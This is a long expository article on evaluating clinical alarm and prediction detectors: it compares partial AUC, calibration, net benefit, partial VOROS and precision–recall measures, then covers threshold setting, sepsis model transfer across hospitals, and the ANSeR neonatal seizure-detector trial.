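A model is well calibrated if events occur as often as it predicts, so about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% should have the event. The partial area does not reflect calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its full and partial AUC unchanged, yet surgeons who followed the model would then rule out extensive surgery even for women at extremely high risk.

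Milder errors occur in practice. The 894 women had 23% more cancers than ADNEX predicted. If missing a cancer is nine times as bad as operating too extensively, the threshold should be 10%, but because the predicted risks were too low, a threshold of 6% gave the lowest total harm.

Many alarm detectors produce scores that are not meant as probabilities, and evaluators set the threshold from test recordings. Strict calibration matters less for these detectors, but a given score still has to mean the same thing on the ward as in the test. If noisier equipment raised all of Detector A's scores by 0.2, its AUC90 would stay the same, but a threshold of 0.4 would behave as 0.2 did before and flag 40% of quiet windows instead of 10%.

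Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting four things:

- the full AUC;
- a smoothed calibration plot;
- net benefit with a decision curve, or a similar measure of clinical usefulness;
- a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the event.

The version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), makes the same recommendation.

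Van Calster and colleagues would replace the partial AUC with the full AUC, even though the full AUC gives more weight to unusable settings. They would use the AUC only to measure how well a model separates patients with and without the event, and the decision curve to show whether the model is useful. This approach distinguishes Detectors A and B, which have the same full AUC. If missing a seizure window is as bad as ten false windows, Detector A's best setting is worth 110 seizure windows found without false alarms, and Detector B's is worth 90. But a reader who looks only at the full AUC, the first item on the list, would still consider them equal.

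### When nobody has settled the costs

Developers often don't know where a hospital will use their detector or how it will weigh missed events against false alarms, which makes net benefit at a single threshold hard to justify. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, distinguish this situation from choosing a model for a known use. When the hospital's priorities are unknown, they recommend the full AUC because every improvement in the ranking counts equally toward it.

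That goes too far for alarms. A developer may not know how harmful a missed seizure is, but does know that no ward will accept a false positive rate of 60%. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* defends the partial area on similar grounds, using two simulated classifiers whose ROC curves cross. The partial area up to a 10% false positive rate distinguished them when the full AUC could not, and its values stayed the same whether events made up half of all cases or one in 100.

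That stability helps when comparing results across datasets, but Van Calster and colleagues object to it. In the same simulations, a single point on the ROC curve had a precision of 0.87 when one case in ten was an event and 0.39 when one in 100 was. A ward might accept an alarm with the higher precision but switch off one with the lower.

A ceiling on alarms is a real constraint, and net benefit alone does not include it. But converting staff capacity or tolerance for false alarms into a false positive rate requires the prevalence, so a developer who doesn't know the hospital can't know the right limit on that rate. The reply therefore justifies leaving out the far right of the ROC curve, but not stopping at exactly 10% or giving every rate below that the same weight.

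Limits on alarms don't always settle the choice either. Suppose the hospital comparing Detectors C and D accepts at most 2.5 false alarms for each true one and can answer 300 alarms over the 2,000 patient-shifts. Detector D raises 270 alarms, with 2.4 false ones for each true one, so both detectors meet these limits, and the hospital still has to decide how bad a miss is before it can choose between them.

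### Partial VOROS

Ratigan and colleagues designed the partial VOROS, short for "volume over the ROC surface", to combine limits on alarms with uncertain costs. It extends an earlier measure that included costs but no limits.

The first step is to mark the settings that meet both limits. On the ROC graph, the minimum precision is a line rising from the bottom left corner (see the section on choosing the range). The maximum number of alarms is a line that slopes down to the right, because a detector that finds more events can raise fewer false alarms before reaching the limit. The feasible region lies above the precision line and to the left of the capacity line.

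For this hospital, the feasible region has four sides and covers about 6% of the graph. It extends to a false positive rate of about 11% at 86% sensitivity and narrows to a point at zero sensitivity. If the hospital could answer fewer than 100 alarms, even a perfect detector would fall outside the region, because it would raise 100 alarms. If the hospital could answer more than 350, the capacity limit would have no effect because the precision limit would be stricter everywhere.

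The second step is to calculate the cost of each setting. Ratigan and colleagues define a parameter t, which is different from the threshold t in net benefit:

t = (cost of a false alarm × non-events) / (cost of a false alarm × non-events + cost of a miss × events)

The weight t is the share of total harm that would come from false alarms if the detector got every case wrong. A setting with false positive rate f and sensitivity s has a harm of t·f + (1 − t)(1 − s), on a scale from 0 for perfect detection to 1 for getting every case wrong. If a miss does as much harm as 20 false alarms, t is 0.49, and the harm is 0.15 for Detector D and 0.18 for Detector C.

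In the third step, the evaluator draws a line with slope t/(1 − t) through the detector's feasible setting with the lowest loss. All points on this line have the same loss, and points below it have a higher loss. The detector's score is the share of the feasible region below the line. If a miss counts as much as 20 false alarms, Detector D scores 58% and Detector C 50%. If it counts as much as ten, Detector C scores 58% and Detector D 51%.

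The last step is to average these shares over the range of costs the hospital considers plausible, using the best threshold at each cost. Ratigan and colleagues usually give equal weight to each ratio of false-alarm cost to miss cost. For ratios from 1/20 to 1/10, Detector D scores 0.55 and Detector C 0.54, so the two are nearly equal for a hospital that cannot narrow the range further.

This answers most of the decision-theory objection, because the measure makes the prevalence, the limits and the costs explicit. But the result is harder to explain than net benefit because it is a share of a region on a graph rather than a number of patients. A hospital that agrees on one cost can get the same ranking more simply by discarding every setting that breaks a limit and comparing the net benefit of the rest.

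### Choosing models for intensive care

Ratigan and colleagues tested whether the measure leads to better choices. They used two databases of intensive care patients, MIMIC-IV and eICU, to predict from the first 48 hours of a stay whether the patient would die later in that stay. About 11% did. They used each strategy to choose one of more than 140 combinations of model and settings, and to set its thresholds, on validation patients. They then measured the cost on separate test patients, with 7,861 stays in MIMIC-IV and 19,267 in eICU.

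In the lenient scenario, at least 15% of alarms had to be true, the model could flag up to half of all patients, and a miss cost six to nine times as much as a false alarm. In the strict scenario, at least 50% of alarms had to be true, the model could flag at most 10% of patients, and a miss cost 20 to 40 times as much as a false alarm. The table shows average test costs, where lower is better.

| Strategy | MIMIC-IV, lenient | MIMIC-IV, strict | eICU, lenient | eICU, strict |
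|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VOROS, which ignores the limits | 0.261 | 0.640 | 0.319 | 0.772 |
| Largest partial area | 0.303 | 0.538 | 0.336 | 0.707 |
| Highest sensitivity within the limits | 0.302 | 0.538 | 0.336 | 0.707 |
| Partial VOROS | 0.261 | 0.538 | 0.319 | 0.707 |

In the lenient scenario on MIMIC-IV, choosing by partial area led to a 16% higher cost than choosing by partial VOROS. In the strict scenario, both strategies led to the same curve and performed equally well.

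Ratigan and colleagues calculated the partial area in this experiment over the feasible region, so it already accounted for prevalence, precision and capacity. It is not the same partial area used in AUC90. An area calculated over a plain band of false positive rates, which ignores all three factors, might have done worse, but they did not test one.

The 16% gap reflects the choice of threshold as well as the choice of model. After choosing a model by partial area, the researchers set its threshold to give the highest sensitivity within the limits, whatever the costs. They set the thresholds of models chosen by partial VOROS to minimize cost. According to the published precisions and alarm counts, the partial-area model raised 3,919 of a permitted 3,930 alarms and found about 88% of deaths, while the partial VOROS model raised about 2,310 and found about 72%. The partial-area model therefore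 raised about 11 more false alarms for each additional death it found, although the researchers counted a miss as equal to only six to nine false alarms.

A hospital using the partial-area model could have avoided at least some of this cost by raising its threshold. A fairer test of the partial area would set each chosen model's threshold to minimize cost. Until someone runs that test, the experiment is only weak evidence that the partial area picks the wrong curve, though it is good evidence against setting thresholds without regard to cost.

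In the eICU results, models that met a limit on the validation patients did not always meet it on the test patients. In the lenient scenario, the partial-area model raised 9,631 alarms on the validation patients, just below the limit of about 9,634, but 9,800 on the test patients. In the strict scenario, three of the four strategies chose the model whose precision fell to 44%, as mentioned earlier. Ratigan and colleagues attribute such shortfalls to chance differences between patients. Selection probably contributed too, because searching for the most sensitive setting that meets a limit favours settings that met it by luck.

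A model can also meet a strict limit while detecting very little. Judging from the published figures, the strict scenario's best model found only about 31% of deaths in MIMIC-IV and 9% in eICU. The full VOROS strategy kept its precision above 50% in eICU, but it raised only 19 alarms among more than 19,000 patients.

In the reanalysis described earlier, Ratigan and colleagues applied the measure to scores already in use: NEWS, NEWS2 and the Rothman Index. They tried minimum precisions from 10% to 60% and capacities from 0.5% to 70% of cases, and declared a winner only if its partial VOROS was more than 0.01 ahead.

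At that study's prevalence of 4.6%, their assumptions made a missed deterioration as bad as anywhere from about nine to about 2,000 false alarms, although half the weight fell between nine and 18. A hospital that considers a miss as bad as 40 false alarms would need to repeat the calculation with its own range before relying on the study's choice of best detectors.

### The dispute over precision–recall curves

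Other researchers use the area under the precision–recall curve instead of the ROC curve for rare events. This measure is appealing for alarms because precision is close to what staff experience. In 2015, Saito and Rehmsmeier made the best-known argument for it in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, using simulated classifiers that ranged from random to perfect.

The advice is still common. *A novel use of AI for prediction of clinical deterioration* (2026) uses the precision–recall area as its main measure because only 22% of its cases were positive, and describes the ordinary AUC as prone to inflation in such data.

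The simulations in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* contradict the claim that rare events inflate AUC. As events became rarer, each classifier's AUC stayed the same while its precision–recall area fell sharply. Subtracting the score for random guessing, dividing by it or rescaling did not remove the effect. Precision–recall areas from recordings with different prevalences are therefore not comparable. But when two detectors run on the same recordings, prevalence is the same for both, and the choice of measure depends on which mistakes it should penalize most.

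McDermott and colleagues answer that question mathematically. They consider a mistake in which an event scores just below a non-event, with no other case in between. Correcting any such mistake raises the full AUC by the same amount, but raises the precision–recall area more if the two scores are high.

Correcting an error near the top of the ranking can raise average precision, the usual estimate of the precision–recall area, far more than correcting one lower down. Suppose the example baby's highest-scoring window is quiet and the next is a seizure. Swapping them raises average precision by 0.0025. Swapping a similar pair at ranks 1,000 and 1,001, with 180 seizure windows found by that point, raises it by less than a millionth. The partial area is cruder, because it counts every correction within its limit equally and corrections beyond the limit not at all.

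McDermott and colleagues conclude that the precision–recall area suits problems where false positives are much worse than misses, such as choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests. Alarms fit this description only partly, because a false alarm does far less harm than a missed cardiac arrest. But staff can answer only a limited number of alarms, so the highest scores still matter most.

They also warn that the precision–recall area can favour groups in which events are more common. In one simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of the other had the event. When they repeatedly kept whichever random change most improved the precision–recall area, the AUC rose in the 5% group and fell in the 1% group. When they selected changes by AUC instead, the AUC rose in both groups. On four real datasets, results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, but the bias grew as the difference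 in prevalence widened.

A detector for newborns could develop the same problem if seizures were much more common in one group of babies than in another. The partial area might have this problem too, because it also depends on the highest-scoring cases, but McDermott and colleagues did not test that.

Their search of more than 1.5 million papers found 424 stating that the precision–recall area is better for rare events. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The number of papers recommending the measure is therefore poor evidence that it suits alarms, though this doesn't show that it is a bad choice.

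*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both areas for applications that must cap the share of false detections. A low false positive rate does not guarantee such a cap when events are rare. The precision–recall area treats a minimum sensitivity as the constraint and precision as the quantity to maximize. The paper reverses this by maximizing sensitivity while keeping the share of false detections below a limit. This approach is more direct for a ward that knows how many false alarms its staff will accept.

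A compromise is to report both areas and explain what each measures. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (November 2026) does this, using the AUC to measure how well a model ranks patients and average precision to show how many of its most confident predictions are true cases.

### Should evaluators report the Matthews coefficient?

The Matthews correlation coefficient has long had a good reputation for rare events. *The Role of Balanced Training and Testing Data Sets for Binary Classifiers* (2013) calls it "generally regarded as a balanced measure". *Selecting Effective Performance Metrics*, a guide for clinical laboratories, recommends it for rare events, and Kljajic and colleagues recommend it or Pearson's correlation for seizure detectors. But Van Calster and colleagues warn against it because it is improper at most clinically relevant thresholds,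 as is every other measure of yes-or-no classification they examined.

Suppose 1,000 patients include 100 with a 40% risk of deterioration, 200 with a 10% risk and 700 with a 1% risk. If a miss is as bad as 19 false alarms, the alarm should sound for anyone with a risk of at least 5%. A model with the correct probabilities flags the first two groups, finding 60 of the 67 deteriorations and raising 240 false alarms. A second model wrongly gives the middle group a risk of 4%, so it flags only the first group, finding 40 deteriorations and raising 60 false alarms.

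The Matthews coefficient is higher for the wrong model (0.44) than for the correct one (0.35). Net benefit is higher for the correct model, at 47 per 1,000 patients compared with 37 for the wrong one. Similarly, when Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's probabilities to fit the 894 women, calibration improved but nearly all the improper summary measures of classification got worse.

Staff might still prefer the wrong model's alarms, because 40% of them are true, compared with 20% of the correct model's. But the hospital could get the same alarms from the correct model by raising its threshold above 10%, and would then know which deteriorations it had decided to miss.

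Using the Matthews coefficient to choose a threshold is riskier than reporting it for one already chosen. For Detector A, the coefficient is 0.49 at a threshold of 0.8, 0.44 at 0.6 and 0.35 at 0.4, so choosing the highest value means choosing 0.8, which misses half of the seizure time. That threshold is the best of the detector's four settings only if missing one seizure window is less bad than falsely flagging six windows.

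The two sets of advice conflict less over what else to report. Kljajic and colleagues ask for sensitivity, specificity and precision alongside the Matthews correlation coefficient, and Van Calster and colleagues accept these as descriptive additions to their own list. A reader who knows the prevalence, and the sensitivity and specificity at the threshold in use, can calculate both the Matthews coefficient and the net benefit for any weight given to a miss.

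## From a retrospective score to the ward

The partial area averages a detector's sensitivity over many thresholds, but a ward uses only one. Before a hospital installs a detector, someone has to choose that threshold, test it on patients whose data weren't used to choose it, and find out how many alarms it will produce.

### Fixing the threshold

*Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization*, a paper on software that finds malaria parasites in blood samples, recommends a procedure that also suits alarms:

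1. Freeze the software, including any processing of the data before the classifier.
2. Divide the new site's patients into two groups, with no patient in both.
3. Use the first group to correct the scores if necessary, then choose the threshold that meets a target set in advance.
4. Test that threshold once on the second group.

The target for an alarm would usually include a maximum number of false alarms per patient per day. If someone adjusts the threshold after seeing the second group's results, those results are no longer a fair test.

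*Prospective Study of a Multimodal Convulsive Seizure Detection Wearable System* describes a trial of a wrist-worn seizure detector, run to obtain clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires a "fixed-and-frozen" algorithm. The researchers set two targets in advance, for children and adults separately. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity had to lie entirely above 70%, and the device had to raise fewer than two false alarms a day.

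A fixed rule can still give each patient a different threshold. In *Seizure detection using wearable electrocardiogram connected to a smartphone*, the software set each patient's threshold from the first 24 hours of recording, which were meant to include a session on an exercise bike. The median was 1.1 false alarms a day, but four recordings produced 65 of the 90 false alarms. The patients in two of those recordings had skipped the bike session, so their thresholds may have been too low.

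The device detected 90.5% of 42 seizures, but this figure covers only the 47% of patients whose heart rhythm changed enough during a seizure for the method to work. A clinic that gave the device to everyone would probably see lower sensitivity.

### Why specificity changes between hospitals

A threshold can fail badly on new data. *ORDER-DR*, a 2026 paper on software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs, chose a threshold to give at least 95% sensitivity. At that threshold, sensitivity was 94% on test images from the same collection but 43% on a second collection.

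Specificity can also change because the patients are different. Tuttle and colleagues applied one threshold to every patient, and the sepsis model's specificity was 87.6% overall, but 99.2% in patients under 34, 91.1% in those aged 34 to 69 and 67.8% in older patients. If half of a hospital's patients without sepsis were 34 to 69 and the other half were older, the model's specificity there would be about 79% at the same threshold.

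Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the same model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. For each system, they found the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
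| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Median predictions per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |

At the same sensitivity, Michigan wrongly flagged 17% of visits without sepsis and MetroHealth only 4%. Oregon had a lower specificity than MetroHealth but a higher precision, because its sepsis rate was more than three times as high.

The differences have several likely causes. Each health system had tuned the model on its own past patients, so a score of 30 may not mean the same risk everywhere. Patients in Michigan and Oregon stayed longer and received more predictions, so each had more chances to set off a false alarm. Sepsis that begins in the emergency department also seems easier to predict than sepsis that develops later in the stay, and it made up 72% of cases at Emory but only 39% in Michigan.

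The 60% sensitivity itself favors the model. The model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. In Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If all of those cases count as missed, the Michigan sensitivity falls to about 42%.

An early alarm is also of little use if staff have already recognised the problem. When the model correctly predicted sepsis in Michigan, the median alarm came 7.1 hours before staff first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test, but at Emory the median was only 1.4 hours.

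Many hospitals mute repeated alerts for a while. In simulations by Wong and colleagues, an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, but precision stayed low. Tuttle and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute lowered the AUC for individual predictions from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alert, and the mute then blocks a later, useful one. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should therefore test the detector with the mute switched on.

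The safest way to check a threshold is to run the detector silently, as the hospitals in Tuttle's study did. The software calculates scores for current patients but does not show them to staff, so the hospital can count the alarms the threshold would trigger before anyone has to answer them.

### The Cork detector on 70 newborns

The seizure detector from the first section's example is one of the few that researchers have followed from retrospective tests to a randomised trial. In *Validation of an automated seizure detection algorithm for term neonates* (2016), Mathieson, Stevenson and colleagues tested an improved version on 70 newborns from Cork and London whose recordings had not been used to develop it. They included all 35 eligible babies with seizures and chose another 35 at random from those without. The unedited recordings totalled 4,060 hours and contained 2,061 seizures.

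The table shows medians across babies, with the daily rates calculated from the hourly ones.

| Threshold | Seizures detected | False alarms per hour | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52.6% | 0.04 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 64.0% | 0.12 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 75.0% | 0.36 | 9 |
| 0.2 | about 85% | 1.20 | 29 |

Mathieson and colleagues considered thresholds from 0.3 to 0.5 clinically acceptable. They assumed that users would want at least half of seizures detected and would find more than one false alarm every two hours excessive, but they did not base these limits on a survey of staff.

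Even at a threshold of 0.5, the detector raised at least one alarm for 54 of the 70 babies. Only 35 of the 70 had seizures, so at least 19 of the other 35 had a false alarm.

The best threshold therefore depends on what staff want to know. A threshold of 0.8 was best for telling which babies had seizures at all. It correctly classified 30 of the 35 babies with seizures and 31 of the 35 without. The doctors did slightly better, judging by which babies they gave antiseizure drugs. They treated 33 of the babies with seizures and left 30 of the others untreated.

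Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6 worked best for decisions about individual drug doses. Staff had given 53 doses within 90 minutes of seizure activity and 25 with no seizure activity in that period. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector would have supported 45 of the 53 doses but only six of the 25. This suggested that it might reduce unneeded medication, which the later trial could test.

### What caused the false alarms

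Mathieson, Rennie and colleagues (2016), in *In-depth performance analysis of an EEG based neonatal seizure detection algorithm*, examined every false detection in 20 of the 70 babies. They used an earlier version of the detector, which produced more false alarms. The three most common categories were:

| Cause | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing | 278 | 249 | 221 |
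| Sweat | 160 | 97 | 14 |
| No artefact found | 221 | 96 | 46 |

When there was no artefact, the baby's normal EEG was often unusually rhythmic, typically during quiet sleep.

Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 removed 91% of the false detections caused by sweat but only about a fifth of those caused by breathing. Breathing produces a regular rhythm on the EEG that closely resembles a seizure, so the detector gives it a high score. At 0.6, breathing caused 65% of all false detections.

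At a threshold of 0.4, one baby accounted for 232 of the 278 breathing detections. Those 232 made up about 29% of all false detections in the 20 babies.

Breathing, pulse and sweat artefacts often last a long time, so the analysis led to a new version that compares the score with its recent level. At the same sensitivity of 70% of seizure time, this cut false alarms from 0.42 to 0.24 an hour. However, two of the 35 babies with seizures in the larger study still had very high false alarm rates from breathing and pulse artefacts. Staff can learn to recognise these artefacts because they follow the same rhythm as the separate breathing and heart traces.

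### The ANSeR trial

*A machine-learning algorithm for neonatal seizure recognition* reports the trial of this detector, ANSeR, in eight neonatal units in Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK. According to the review *Acute symptomatic seizures in newborns*, this trial was the only published multicentre randomised trial of automated seizure detection in newborns at that time.

Between 2015 and 2017, the researchers randomly assigned 264 babies who had suspected seizures or were at high risk of them, and analysed 258. All had continuous EEG monitoring. For half of them, a bedside laptop also showed the detector's score and sounded an alarm when it passed 0.5. The researchers chose this threshold to keep false alarms very rare, because they feared that staff would otherwise lose confidence in the detector and silence it.

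Staff recorded every hour whether they had recognised a seizure. Specialists later marked the seizures on the full EEG without knowing which group each baby was in. The trial therefore measured how well staff recognised seizures with and without the detector, and did not score the detector alone.

| | With detector | Without detector | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babies with seizures recognised | 26 of 32 (81.3%) | 34 of 38 (89.5%) | −8.2 (−25.0 to 7.7) |
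| Seizure-free babies correctly identified | 81 of 96 (84.4%) | 82 of 92 (89.1%) | −4.8 (−14.1 to 4.6) |
| Seizure hours recognised | 177 of 268 (66.0%) | 177 of 391 (45.3%) | 20.8 (3.6 to 37.1) |
| Recorded seizure hours that were false | 97 of 247 (39.3%) | 80 of 214 (37.4%) | 1.9 (−14.0 to 18.6) |

The detector helped staff recognise more of the hours in which seizures occurred, but it did not help them identify which babies had seizures. The improvement was smaller than the 25 points the researchers designed the trial to detect. The interval around the improvement is wide partly because a few babies with many seizure hours can strongly affect the result.

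The benefit was larger at weekends, when staff recognised 73% of seizure hours with the detector and 37% without it. On weekdays the figures were 64% and 47%. The researchers suggest this was because fewer EEG experts were available at weekends. They decided to compare weekends with weekdays after the trial, so the finding needs confirmation.

The results on unneeded medication are the least reassuring. The researchers counted a dose as inappropriate if specialists had confirmed no seizure in that hour or the one before. Among babies with seizures, 12 of 32 in the detector group received at least one such dose, compared with 12 of 38 in the other group. Among babies without seizures, 10 of 96 (10.4%) in the detector group did, compared with 4 of 92 (4.3%) in the other group. The interval for this difference of 6.1 percentage points runs from −0.3 to 13.5, so the difference could be due to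 chance, but it could also be a substantial harm.

The paper's abstract gives only the comparison for babies with seizures and concludes that the detector is safe, but the trial was too small to support that conclusion firmly. It did not show the reduction in unneeded doses that the earlier recordings had suggested was possible, nor did it show fewer or shorter seizures in the detector group. The Wellcome Trust, Science Foundation Ireland and Nihon Kohden, which made the EEG monitors used with the detector, funded the trial but had no role in its design or analysis.

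### What the ROC curve could not have predicted

No score based on the ROC curve, including AUC90, could have predicted these results. The curve measures how well the detector matches specialists' marks, but the detector's benefit on a ward depends on what staff would have noticed without it. In this trial, staff recognised 45% of seizure hours unaided. A unit whose staff recognised 90% would have much less to gain from the same detector, and one without EEG expertise might gain more, although no trial has tested this.

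Staff could also check the EEG when the score was rising but still below the threshold, or look at the EEG after an alarm and decide that the alarm was false. Six babies with seizures in the detector group went unrecognised, and the detector had failed to alarm for only two of them. The curve doesn't measure how staff use the detector, or whether a false alarm will lead a doctor to give a drug.

Kljajic and colleagues leave workflow and acceptable false alarm rates out of their evaluation framework, but call them an essential next stage.

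### Comparing types of alarm on a surgical ward

For general patients, hospitals have to choose between single-parameter alarms, which respond to one vital sign at a time, and alarms based on early warning scores.

van Rossum, Bekhuis and colleagues (2023), in *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring*, compared the two in 46 patients on Dutch surgical wards. Fourteen of them had a total of 15 complications. The patients wore wireless sensors, but staff could not see the readings, and the researchers worked out afterwards when each type of alarm would have sounded. An alarm gave early warning if it came in the 24 hours before treatment for a complication began.

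| Alarm | Complications with early warning | Alarms per patient per day | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single parameter, hourly | 13 of 15 | 2 | 83.6% |
| Sensor score of 3 or more, hourly | 12 of 15 | 2 | 85% |
| Sensor score of 5 or more, hourly | 10 of 15 | 1.2 | 83% |
| Nurses' own score of 5 or more | 4 of 15 | 0.1 | 54% |

On a ward of 30 patients, single-parameter alarms would sound about 60 times a day, and about 50 of them would be false. The score with a threshold of 5 would reduce the total to 36 but give early warning of three fewer complications. With only 15 complications, this difference could easily be due to chance.

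The number of alarms depended far more on how often the software recalculated the score than on the type of alarm. Using minute-by-minute readings instead of hourly averages raised it from 1.2 to 31 per patient per day at a threshold of 5, and from 2 to 70 at a threshold of 3.

The thresholds in this study also transferred badly from one measuring method to another. The hospital used thresholds of 3 and 5 for scores based on nurses' measurements. But the sensors recorded breathing rates that were on average 9.4 breaths a minute higher than the nurses' counts, and breathing rate contributed heavily to the score. Even among patients without complications, the median patient had an average sensor score of 2.8, so a threshold of 3 was close to normal for this group. van Rossum and colleagues could not determine whether the sensors or the nurses were wrong.

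### Three types of alarm in hospital-at-home care

*The Clinical Utility of Traditional and Machine Learning Alarms* (2026) compared threshold, score and machine-learning alarms in 526 acutely ill patients receiving hospital care at home. Clinical teams had set the threshold alarms for heart rate, breathing rate and falls. The score alarm used NEWS, and the machine-learning alarm flagged unusual patterns in heart rate, breathing and activity. Biofourmis, a company that sells remote monitoring technology, funded the study.

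The researchers counted an alarm as useful if it was linked to a change in the patient's care. The numbers per 100 patient-days below are calculated from the published hourly rates and precision.

| | Threshold alarms | NEWS | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms per 100 patient-days | 317 | 12 | 77 |
| Precision | 7.3% | 24.7% | 18.1% |
| Useful alarms per 100 patient-days | 23 | 3 | 14 |
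| AUC for safety events | 0.557 | 0.578 | 0.656 |

Machine learning had the highest AUC, NEWS had the highest precision, and the threshold alarms produced the largest number of useful alarms. Several useful alarms may concern the same problem, so the threshold alarms did not necessarily catch more problems. But their higher count means that the other two could have reduced alarm fatigue partly by missing problems. Choosing between the three requires a judgement about how bad a miss is, as does calculating net benefit.

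Sigvardt, Mølgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home*, show the same risk more directly. They removed artefacts and required abnormal readings to last longer before an alert, which cut the median from 74 alerts per patient per day to five. Three of the 98 patients had a serious adverse event during monitoring or within a day of its end. In the 24 hours before these events, the unfiltered system would have raised 17, 22 and 34 alerts. The filtered system would have raised 0, 3 and 8, so one patient would have had no warning in that time. Three patients are too few to estimate how many events the filter would miss.

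What counts as an alarm can also change the result. *From perception to response*, a 2026 review of wearable monitors, describes a ward system that raised 972 alerts, of which 878 were technical. Reviewers judged 33 of the other 94 to be true, a precision of 35%. With the technical alerts included, the share that were true warnings about a patient falls to 3.4%.

### What to report

A report on an alarm detector should include:

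- **Threshold:** its value, the data used to choose it, and the software version, including any smoothing or muting.
- **Patients:** their age, how common the event was, and anyone the researchers excluded.
- **Alarms per patient-day:** the median and the range across patients, with technical alarms listed separately.
- **Precision:** the share of alarms that were true, and the definition of a true alarm.
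- **Missed events:** how many there were, how serious they were, and how many patients had an event but no alarm.
- **Timing:** the delay from the start of an event to the alarm, or the advance notice if the detector predicts events, and the average duration of a false alarm. *Temporal Divergence of True and False Alarms in Pediatric Nocturnal Seizure Monitoring* found that false alarms clustered in the early morning, so the time of day is worth reporting too.
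- **Effect on care:** what staff recognised and treated with and without the detector, including unneeded treatment of patients who had no event.
- **Funding:** who paid for the study and whether they sell the detector or equipment used with it.
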